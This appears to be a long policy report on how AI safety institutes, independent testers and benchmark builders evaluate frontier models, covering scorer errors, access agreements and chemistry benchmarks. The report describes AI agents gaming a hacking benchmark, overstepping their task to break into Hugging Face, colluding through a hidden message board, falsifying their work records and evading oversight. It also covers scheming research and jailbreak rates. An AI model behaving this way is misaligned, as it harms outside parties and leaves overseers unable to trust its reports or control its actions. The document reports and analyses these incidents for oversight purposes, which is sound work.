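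UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two scorers disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, and were usually too lenient. Sometimes they classified a malicious request as harmless, or passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask for clarification. In the chat exercise, the scorer's most common mistake was to pass an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help. One chat model, which had to keep the password "Delta012" secret, replied in French that it could not reveal the password but that it was not "Delta012". The scorer marked the password as kept secret, even though the reply contained it.

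Politeness in Farsi also caused scoring errors. Refusals often begin with an explanation, because a blunt no can seem rude, and the scorer missed refusals that did not come at the start of the answer.

An automated scorer can agree with human reviewers on most answers and still miss many of the unacceptable ones. Japan's institute checked 400 answers from one chat model. Reviewers found 81 of them unacceptable, and the scorer caught 41 of those. It still agreed with the reviewers on 90% of the answers because it raised no false alarms. For the other model, it agreed on 95% of the answers but missed 19 of the 30 unacceptable ones.

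Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Japan's figures for one agent's English results, converted from percentages into numbers of tasks, are an extreme case:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Passed by people | Passed by the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Hidden malicious instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Ordinary job that needs care | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Total | 156 | 88 | 88 |

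The scorer's marks and the marks used to check them both give the agent a pass rate of 56%, but they differ on at least 30 tasks. Anyone comparing only the totals would think the scorer was perfect. Institutes need to compare the marks task by task and report each kind of task separately.

Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. Most languages had few reviewers, and some reviewers in South Korea judged the same answer differently when they saw it again. But reviewers' disagreements can show where the marking rules are unclear, for example on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

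### The same test in Korea and Singapore

South Korea and Singapore tried to fix some of these problems in a smaller exercise. They wrote 11 realistic office and customer service scenarios and replaced general questions with specific ones, such as whether any email had disclosed a password-like access key. Each institute ran every scenario ten times with three models.

The scorer disagreed with people on 6% to 7% of the marks for doing the job correctly, but on 18% of the marks for safety. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that the two institutes also got very different results. The best model did the whole job correctly and safely in 39% of Singapore's runs and 8% of South Korea's. Both institutes, however, ranked the three models in the same order.

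The institutes attribute the gap to differences in their set-ups and in the software around the model. If a government required a score of 30%, the best model would pass in Singapore but fail in South Korea. Rankings from different institutes may therefore be easier to compare than absolute scores.

### What the members gained

In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, which draws on some of these lessons and covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, getting a model's best performance and finding faults in a test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as advice for third-party evaluators, so it could also help evaluators outside government.

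Joint tests also let countries take part in testing before they have many staff of their own. Australia joined the July 2025 exercise before it had an institute, using specialists from four outside organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

In May 2026 Britain and Australia agreed to work together more closely. Their institutes will share information about what new models can do, do joint research and develop testing methods, and they may exchange staff, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, so it stands to gain more at first, since copying a working method is much quicker than inventing one.

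But neither government's summary of the agreement promises access to models. AISI can pass on some findings, but when a developer lets AISI test an unreleased model, that does not give Australia permission to test it. Australia would also depend on Britain's access, which the White House interrupted four months later.

Institutes have mostly gained early access to models through their own relations with developers. NIST reported that the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024. They ran separate but complementary tests and gave OpenAI the results before the launch. This was closer to a division of labour than the network's exercises were, but these two institutes already had the best access.

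The language tests also left out the gravest risks. They covered fraud, privacy and ordinary crime, while the hacking tests did not compare languages. A safeguard that stops a question about pathogens in English may not stop it in Telugu. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says more work is needed on how cultural blind spots affect weapons and hacking risks.

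### Should each institute specialise?

Under one proposal, each institute would take responsibility for a risk area or a region. In the earlier example of 600 test campaigns a year, five institutes could each take one of the five risk areas and run 120 campaigns a year, or two to five at a time if all were light. A medium-sized team could manage that, whereas running all 600, at 12 to 23 at a time, would strain even AISI.

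Dividing the work by region would improve coverage but would not reduce the total work. Running all 600 campaigns in ten languages would take 6,000 campaigns. Regional institutes would have to choose the tests where language matters most, which are probably the safeguard tests, and write some tasks themselves, as Kenya did.

If institutes specialised by risk area, states would have to trust each other with secrets. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material on weapons and hacking. That is sensible for publication, but if partners withhold such material from each other, a country may receive a verdict on a model's biological risks without seeing the test questions. That country could not find a mistake like the one in the pilot, which came to light because the teams shared their code and records.

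Standards could also conflict. The AI Office has to judge models against EU law, and a British or Japanese result may not show whether a model complies. If two institutes got results as different as those of South Korea and Singapore, a developer could quote the more favourable one.

Relying on one institute for each risk would also leave gaps when that institute had to stop testing. Britain's AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about nine weeks in 2026. If the network had left all such testing to AISI, no other institute would have been ready to take over.

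Partial specialisation would avoid some of these problems. Each institute could lead in one area while another repeated a tenth of its tests, which would add 60 campaigns a year in the example. The second institute would need access to the tasks and the full records, and the developer's permission to test any model that was not yet public. Open-weight models are the easiest place to start because they don't require this permission.

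## Independent testers and the access they are given

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers spent six days inside OpenAI studying how its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. They read the agents' reasoning and published some unflattering findings. But they could answer only seven agreed questions, and they could not run the model behind most of the attack.

Third-party evaluators can fill some of the gaps that governments leave, particularly by studying how models behave while companies are still developing them. But they generally have no legal right of access, and the developer decides how much time and computing power they get.

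### Who the testers are and who pays them

Third-party evaluators tend to specialise. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, name several:

- METR measures how well models carry out long, general tasks by themselves.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend.
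- Irregular concentrates on hacking.
- The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute works on safety and security audits.

METR and Apollo also study how models behave, which takes no secret knowledge about weapons. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes models that cheated even though they knew it went against the user's wishes. Apollo Research (2024) describes a demonstration it built for the Bletchley summit, in which a model under pressure strategically deceived its user.

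Apollo Research has since moved some of its effort away from testing. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranks research into the causes of scheming first and evaluations second, because Apollo can't use tests of today's models to predict what the next generation will do.

METR relies mainly on donations and does not charge developers for its assessments, although it accepts free use of their models. The companies Irregular and EquiStamp sell testing work, and Apollo offers a monitoring tool called Watcher. A tester that earns money from developers has a reason not to upset them. Relying on donations avoids that problem but limits a tester's growth to what donors will fund.

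### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into through the intended flaw, and agents assigned to them began looking for ways to cheat.

Some agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in an internal system they all used to download software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

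The agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym was scored. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed a scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had cheated. They hoped data on Hugging Face would show them how to fool the scorer. OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. They identified the attack as outside their task but joined in to help the group. About 7% of the agents whose records METR examined also falsified part of those records to make it look as if they had run a different command. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments.

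### What METR could and could not check

OpenAI originally invited the researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, for two days at the end of July. They returned twice in August after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' raw reasoning, and let them question nine of its researchers.

The extra visits gave METR much better evidence. OpenAI had selected the first roughly 285 records by searching for signs of the break-in, so METR could not have reliably estimated from them how many agents took part. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied records of nearly every agent that had used the main message board. METR checked this by tracing 100 random messages to their authors, and concluded that the agents in its data produced well over 95% of the board's activity.

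The largest gap in METR's access was the internal OpenAI model that about 95% of the agents ran on. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as a research prototype never intended for release. OpenAI had cut off access to the model after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR therefore could not repeat the exercise with clearer instructions or only solvable tasks to see whether the agents would still attack. AISI's researchers could run this kind of experiment after their own incident because they still had access to Mythos 5.

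The agreement also ruled out several important questions:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs worked

It also did not cover the agents' later hack of OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report, published the same day, covers events before and after the attack. METR did not see that report in advance and had no mandate to check it. The public has to rely on OpenAI's account for most of what happened outside one week in July.

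### Using a model to investigate itself

Six days was far too little time for three researchers to read the evidence. METR says that many records ran to millions of tokens. If the average record was five million tokens, or roughly 3.75 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read one. Even working 12 hours a day, the three researchers would have had only 216 hours between them.

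They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents. OpenAI first let the agents process 40 million tokens a minute and later raised the limit to 400 million. If each record is five million tokens long, reading all 1,300 once would take about 2 hours 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the second. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits.

The agents reading the records ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The first AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer treated the first's account as possibly exaggerated because other agents had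 approved the change.

METR checked samples by hand but expects that some errors remain, and it can't rule out that Sol misled it on purpose. A model from another developer would have been less likely to share Sol's biases. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the descriptions of the agents' motives, because METR could check the counts in other ways.

### How independent the investigation was

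OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the terms. It limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except in the cases METR marked in the text.

METR also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of its editing decisions. It still stands by its conclusions.

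One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that the report should not be called independent, because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The commenter wanted investigators to have powers like those of the American agency that investigates air crashes, granted by law if necessary. Another commenter, replying to a complaint about the investigation's narrow scope, pointed out that OpenAI had at least let the researchers return twice when their first data proved inadequate.

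The researchers saw the raw evidence and published findings that OpenAI had little reason to welcome, so their answers deserve more trust than a company's report on itself. But OpenAI's influence over the questions matters more than its deletions, because readers can't learn the answer to a question that nobody was allowed to investigate.

In July, METR had already called on companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It had recently documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

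The Hugging Face investigation took up to 18 working days on site, based on three people working six days each. If METR gave the same effort to 36 incidents, it would need up to 648 working days, or about three years of one person's time, and $14 million in computing credits. Most incidents are much smaller, but someone would have to look at them all to find the serious ones.

### Days instead of weeks

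OpenAI gave METR better access than testers usually describe. In July, several testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they were getting far less time with models before release, sometimes days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers. The developer capped their use of it, so they quickly reached the limit and could not run large tests.

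Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these problems come from testers' dependence on voluntary access. "You have to stay on their good side," he said of the developers. A tester that complains publicly about getting only five days of access may get none next time, so the public probably hears about only some of the problems.

A simple illustration shows how much a usage cap matters. Suppose a developer allows its outside testers 500 million tokens a day in total, and one run of a long hacking test uses 100 million, the limit AISI set in its tests of Claude Mythos. The number of runs each tester can do is

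(daily cap × days) ÷ (tokens per run × number of testers).

The last column of the table shows the highest true success rate that would still be compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with the model failing every run.

| Access | Runs per tester | Success rate the tester could not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days, one tester | 25 | 11% |
| 5 days, three testers | 8 | 31% |
| 20 days, one tester | 100 | 3% |
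| 20 days, three testers | 33 | 9% |

Eight runs are fewer than the ten attempts AISI made at one task, The Last Ones. A model that succeeds almost a third of the time could fail all eight by chance. If a tester spent the first day getting its software to work with the new model, only six runs would be left.

The tester could cut each run to 10 million tokens and do 83 runs instead of eight. But AISI found that low token limits understate a model's ability, so the tester has to accept either too few runs or runs that are too short.

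A tester working at the highest rate OpenAI allowed METR would use up the daily cap in this example in 75 seconds. METR used its allowance mainly to read existing records, which takes less computing power than running new tests, but the comparison suggests that a large developer can provide much more computing power when it wants to.

### Three levels of access

Time and computing power are of limited use if testers can see only a model's answers. Hurel and colleagues adopt three levels of access from earlier research:

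- Level 1, "black-box" access: the tester can send the model questions and read its answers, with only basic documentation.
- Level 2, "grey-box" access: the tester also sees some of the model's workings, such as its raw reasoning or the probabilities it gives to possible next words. The tester may be able to train it further.
- Level 3, "white-box" access: the tester can examine the model's weights, internal calculations and training data, along with the developer's own test results and design documents.

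With level 1 access, testers can try only a limited number of questions and may misunderstand why the model gave an answer. The model's raw reasoning can show, for example, that it refused a question because the question looked like a test. When the written reasoning is misleading, level 3 access could help because testers can look for signs of deception in the model's internal calculations. Methods for doing this are still immature.

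METR's access does not match any single level of this scale. It had the main model's raw reasoning, which belongs to level 2, but could not query that model, which even level 1 allows. An agreement between a developer and a tester therefore needs to specify the level of access and which models, records and dates it covers.

### What could go wrong at each level

Deeper access also gives a thief or a careless tester more to work with. Hurel and colleagues rated these dangers after three workshops with developers, testers and security specialists. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, and "medium" means that the access makes the attack noticeably easier. These are some of their ratings:

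| What the tester can use | Level | Copying the model | Tampering with it | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 1–2 | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Internal workings, read only | 2–3 | High | – | Medium | High |
| Internal workings, with changes | 2–3 | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | 2–3 | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | 1–2 | – | Low | Medium | High |
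| Computers running the model | 2–3 | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Even ordinary questions carry some risk, because a competitor can collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model to imitate them. The ability to change a model is the most dangerous kind of access, because someone could remove its safeguards or train it to misbehave when given a secret phrase, and the change would affect everyone who later used that copy.

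The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google, which has an interest in restricting access, helped pay for the project that produced the list of dangers, although evaluators also took part. The ratings also leave out how much a tester adds to an existing danger. For example, bypassing safeguards through ordinary questions is rated high, but any customer can try that once a model is public.

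There is little public evidence of testers causing serious leaks. The closest case in the RUSI report is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the complete model appeared on a file-sharing network. Most of the other examples involve criminals, contractors or ordinary business software. That is somewhat reassuring, but companies disclose few such incidents, so there may be others.

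### Why developers are cautious, and what might help

Frontier models are expensive to develop, and a stolen copy could help a competitor or a hostile state. Developers also worry about their reputations and about revealing how they train models. OpenAI said it limited quotations in METR's report to protect its intellectual property. There is no common standard for secure access, so each company negotiates its own terms, and a cautious company can refuse access without specifying the risk that concerns it.

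Hurel and colleagues propose measures for each danger. Testers could work with a model's weights on protected computers that prevent copying. They would log in with physical security keys and passwords that expire when the test ends. Developers could screen the testers' staff and record their sessions. Contracts would require testers to delete sensitive data and report breaches quickly, and could protect good-faith researchers from being sued.

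Most of these are ordinary security practices that banks and software companies already use, so a large developer should be able to afford them. A small non-profit may struggle more, especially if each developer demands different checks. Hurel and colleagues therefore want developers, testers and governments to agree on common terms and standards, so that a tester could prepare once for several companies.

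Some of the measures would make tests less reliable. Recording every session could reveal the test questions to the developer. The European Commission can order a developer to switch off the logs, but a private tester cannot. An independent organisation could hold the logs and open them only after a suspected breach.

Better security would remove a good reason for refusing access, but companies may have other reasons, such as a tight release schedule or fear of bad publicity. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice promise evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but the code doesn't define "sufficient", so a developer that offers five days can say it has kept its promise.

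### The case for testing during development

OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the Hugging Face attack, so a longer test before release would not have prevented it. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote on X in July that public release was no longer the important barrier. He argued that a capable model with bad goals can already do harm during training or a company's internal tests.

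Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model is not enough. Serious harm may occur while a company is using the model internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether anyone monitors all of its agents. Finally, models increasingly recognise tests, so their behaviour in a short evaluation may not be typical.

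Events in the weeks before the attack support the first two reasons. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood researcher on the team. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) also reports earlier warnings. An outside tester with access to training records in June could have noticed these signs. But OpenAI's own staff could have noticed them too, and the company did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Besides access, outsiders would need good monitoring tools and enough time to use them.

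*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which AISI published on 12 October, similarly says that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. It adds that progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage those risks. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the paper as guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate models.

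AISI plans to develop good practice with companies rather than impose requirements, and this practice could later form the basis of technical standards. It has some experience of this kind of work, since one of its teams tries to get past the monitors that developers use to watch their own agents. But a voluntary approach gives AISI the same weakness as METR and Apollo, because a company can withhold the models or records that worry it most.

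Testing during development would not replace testing before release. A model can change a great deal in the last stages of training, and its safeguards may not exist until near the end. An early test may therefore find a fault that the developer later fixes, or miss one that further training introduces.

### What embedded testers would need

Apollo Research proposes embedded evaluations, a kind of long-term testing inside companies that the EU's AI Office plans to discuss in January. According to Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier AI companies committed in September to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment.

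Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods used to align and control it. An embedded tester would try to disprove these claims. The right-hand column gives the access each check would probably require.

| The developer's claim | What a tester would need |
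|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training tasks, scoring rules and records of training runs |
| Tests found no tendency towards subversion | Versions of the model from different stages, and computing power to test them |
| The model never attempted subversion while in use inside the company | Logs of internal use, including the model's reasoning |
| The company would detect subversive reasoning | The monitoring system, and permission to try to fool it |

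This is much more than level 1 access, and it would have to last for months. RUSI rates long-lasting access as especially dangerous when testers can change a model or reach the computers it runs on, because an attacker could keep using an account that nobody had closed. But a tester could check most of Apollo's claims by reading records and running tests, without permission to alter the developer's main copy of the model.

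Checking the claims may also become harder. Hobbhahn (2026) warned in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting weaker. If models learn to hide their intentions from monitors, testers could get every log they asked for and still miss the misalignment.

Staffing is a more immediate limit. Placing four embedded testers at each of the five developers in the earlier example would take 20 people with rare skills, all of whom the developers might want to hire themselves. In May, Apollo had three people in its San Francisco office and hoped to have more than ten there by the end of the year. Governments could lend staff or pay for some of the work, which would also make testers less dependent on the developers.

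The first trials have begun, and *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Jotautaitė, 2026) reports that Apollo has announced a pilot with OpenAI. Apollo warns that such arrangements may achieve little if testers lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect the company's decisions. A useful agreement would therefore state in advance what the testers may publish and which findings would make the company stop training or delay a release.

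## Benchmarks built outside government: DualChem and others

In October 2026 Scale AI, an American company that prepares training data and tests for AI developers, published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. It built the benchmark under an agreement with CAISSI and ran it on more than 30 models. CAISSI has funding for perhaps 22 to 33 staff and would have struggled to do this alone.

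An outside benchmark provides expert labour that an institute lacks, and testers can rerun it on each new model. But it doesn't give anyone access to unreleased models, and it becomes less useful as models improve or are trained on its questions. Many of the organisations that build benchmarks also have close ties to AI developers.

### Build once, run many times

Once experts have written a benchmark's tasks and agreed on the answers, testing another model takes mainly computing power, though marking its answers can still be a lot of work. In the earlier example, five developers together release 40 models a year, which would give 24,000 answers to DualChem's 600 questions. If a chemist spent five minutes on each answer, marking them all would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's time. An automatic scorer would be much faster, but it could make the kinds of mistakes the institutes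 found in their joint tests.

Scale AI said when it announced the partnership in February 2025 that developers could test a model once and share the results with institutes around the world. It argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own costly testing operations, which probably couldn't keep up with demand. FedScoop reported that Scale was the first outside evaluator the American institute had authorised to test models on its behalf. Scale AI (2025) later announced a partnership with South Korea's institute.

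DualChem, the first benchmark from the American partnership, came out 20 months after the announcement. The busy developer in the earlier example would have released about 13 models in that time. Scale and CAISI may have done other work together, but Scale would not discuss it.

### Who wrote DualChem and how models did

"Dual-use" knowledge can serve good and bad purposes. Instructions for purifying a chemical, for example, may help a student finish an experiment or someone else make a poison. Many safety benchmarks consist of openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise by their wording. DualChem instead uses questions that a legitimate researcher might ask.

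Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. The questions cover designing molecules, making and purifying them, checking the results and managing information. The government chose chemistry as the benchmark's subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISSI and other government specialists advised on its scope and question categories.

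Scale scored the models on accuracy. It also looked at whether they recognised a question as dual-use, whether they refused to answer, and how well their judgements of risk matched those of experts. In a separate comparison, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry attempted dual-use tasks with and without a model's help. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, gives these approximate results:

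| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Models, on average | 50% |
| Best models | 67% |
| Chemistry graduates without a model | 32% |
| Chemistry graduates with a model | 48% |

With 600 questions, each model's score has a margin of error of about four percentage points. A gap of two or three points between two models could therefore be due to chance, but the best models' lead over the average is too large for that.

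The graduates got about 50% more answers right with a model's help, but still did much worse than the best models did alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for computer-based biology tasks: novices with a model were about four times as accurate as novices without one, but the models often did better alone. The novices were not getting all the help the models could give, so a model's own score can overstate how much it helps a beginner today, although the beginner may learn to use it better.

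The two studies do not show that models help more in biology than in chemistry. The chemistry graduates already answered 32% of the questions correctly, so even a perfect score would have been only about three times as high.

### Models that see a risk and answer anyway

The models often identified a question as dual-use and then gave a substantive answer. Flagging a risk was only weakly connected to refusing. For example, if a model flagged a risk in 60 of 100 questions, then refused 6 of those 60 (10%) and 3 of the other 40 (7.5%), flagging the risk would have made little difference to whether it refused.

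Most people who ask about laboratory methods have good reasons, so answering a dual-use question is often right. A high answer rate is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards are bad. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but Scale did not find that pattern. The models' ratings of how serious a risk was also agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. This is stronger evidence of a problem, because it suggests that the models can't reliably identify which questions to refuse.

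DualChem still measures only part of the danger. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says an evaluation of dangerous ability should establish how much a model adds to the tools an attacker already has, and which obstacle it removes. Scale's comparison with unaided graduates partly establishes the first. But an attacker who gets more chemistry questions right still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a written test cannot show whether those needs would stop him.

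### What the government got

CAISSI got a chemical test without hiring the people who wrote it. Scale keeps the questions private so developers cannot train models on them. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning they learn to do well on a test without gaining the ability it measures.

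The public also benefited, because Scale was free to publish its results. CAISSI has largely stopped publishing its own results on new American models. An outside partner can therefore keep some information public when a government restricts its own testers.

Scale builds the benchmark and runs the tests, while the government interprets the results and decides what to do. This saves CAISSI staff time but makes it depend on Scale's work. CAISSI could check some of that work by rerunning a tenth of the questions on 30 models. This would produce only 1,800 answers, enough to reveal a serious mistake in the marking.

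### Scale's ties to the companies it tests

Scale also sells services to AI developers. Its frontier data team helps OpenAI and Google improve their models, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*. Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in the company, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). Scale's chairman, Alexandr Wang, is also Meta's chief AI officer. Its chief executive, Francis deSouza, came from Google Cloud, as Dina (2026) reported in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*.

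There is no public evidence that these ties affected DualChem's results. But Scale has a reason to avoid embarrassing its customers, and Meta's lack of votes matters less because a Meta executive chairs Scale. Scale also has reason to please its government customers, which include the US Defense Department.

Another risk is that the test questions could influence the training data. If the same chemists write DualChem questions and a developer's training material, they might reuse ideas without copying any questions. The developer's model would then do better on DualChem than on an equally hard test written by someone else. Scale can reduce this risk by keeping the chemists who write the questions separate from those who write training material. CAISSI could check for the problem by writing 100 new questions of the same kind and seeing whether any model scores much lower on them than on DualChem.

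Scale would also profit from a larger role for outside testers. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) calls third-party evaluators "the backbone" of the testing system it proposes for the United States. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could easily build similar tests in any area the government cares about. It probably could, given its access to experts, but the government should treat the claim as a supplier's sales pitch and compare Scale's offer with the cost of doing more of the work itself.

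### Inspect, the software several institutes share

A benchmark needs software to put the tasks to a model and mark the answers. AISI's software, Inspect, is free and open source, so anyone can read and change its code. A test in Inspect has three main parts:

- The dataset contains the tasks and usually the correct answers.
- The solver controls how the model works on a task, including its instructions and tools.
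- The scorer marks the result.

A tester can reuse all three parts to test a different model. An institute can also give the complete test to another institute to run in the same way.

Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. They think it could become the standard tool for governments, non-profits and testing companies, but only with sustained government support. That would lower the cost of starting a testing company, because new companies wouldn't have to write their own software.

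Shared software would have prevented much of the disagreement over mathematics scores in the network's first joint test, because all three institutes would have extracted answers the same way.

But that disagreement also exposed the mistake in Singapore's test. If all three institutes had used the same faulty scorer, they would have got similar wrong scores and might have taken their agreement as proof that the scores were right. Institutes that share tests therefore still need someone to write an independent version now and then, at least for the most important results.

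### AILuminate and its grades

Most public safety benchmarks test whether a finished product gives harmful answers. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 hazard categories. Its main safety test is at version 1.0, which Ghosh, Frase and colleagues describe in *AILuminate* (2025). In each language, the test has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for official use. A group of AI models marks the answers.

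AILuminate grades a system mainly by comparing it with a reference system. Suppose the reference system gives 240 unacceptable answers to the 12,000 private prompts, or 2%. The grades would then work out as follows:

| Grade | Rule | Unacceptable answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% of all answers | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's number | 12 to 119 |
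| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference system's number | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than 3 times | More than 720 |

In French, for example, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Mini both earned "Good". A model with that grade can give three times as many unacceptable answers as another with the same grade. The grades are therefore more useful for ruling out a bad product than for choosing between two decent ones.

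MLCommons lists models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that met its conditions but are missing from these results because the companies prohibit benchmarking or asked it to leave them out. A public benchmark may therefore depend on the developer's cooperation even after a model is released.

Developers also help shape the test. MLCommons has benchmarked 109 models, and its working group includes people from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Their involvement makes companies more likely to accept the results but also gives them a say in what counts as a violation.

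Version 1.0 tests only one question and answer at a time, so it misses harm that develops over a long conversation. MLCommons is also building a test of how well models resist attempts to trick them. That test is still a draft, at version 0.5, and its results do not name the models tested, so buyers cannot use them to choose a model.

### Newer public results

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a company that tests AI models for harmful abilities, covers newer models and names them. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, and it keeps the test items private. These are some of its results for models from November 2026:

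| Model | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt | Runs in which an agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Even the safeguards with the lowest of these rates offer limited protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 51% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards at least once (1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51). For Gemini 4 Neon, 12 attempts give about the same chance. In practice, a developer may notice repeated attempts and suspend the account.

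A benchmark that counts only refused harmful requests gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduced an index that also counts how often a model answers harmless requests, though it gives more weight to refusing harmful ones.

That weight can decide which model ranks first. Suppose Model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while Model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. If the refusal rate counts twice as much as the answer rate, A scores 86 and B scores 92. If it counts five times as much, A scores 93 and B scores 91. A hospital and a children's homework service might reasonably choose different weights, so both should look at the two rates separately.

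Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services, including any filters, but runs open-weight models without separate safety filters. These are the conditions an attacker would face in each case. Because filters may affect the closed models' results, the index provides little evidence of which model had the better safety training.

### How benchmarks age

Frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation, when it launched in March 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The gap of almost 30 points shows how much a low standard score can understate a model's ability.

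Chemistry scores have risen quickly too. In November OpenAI published MedChemBench, a benchmark of 99 questions about drug research. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released widely in July, scored 58.2%, while September's GPT-6 Astra scored 83.3%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026). A similar rise of 25 points would take the best DualChem score from 67% to 92%. The two tests differ, so DualChem may stay useful for longer, but Scale should probably start planning its replacement now.

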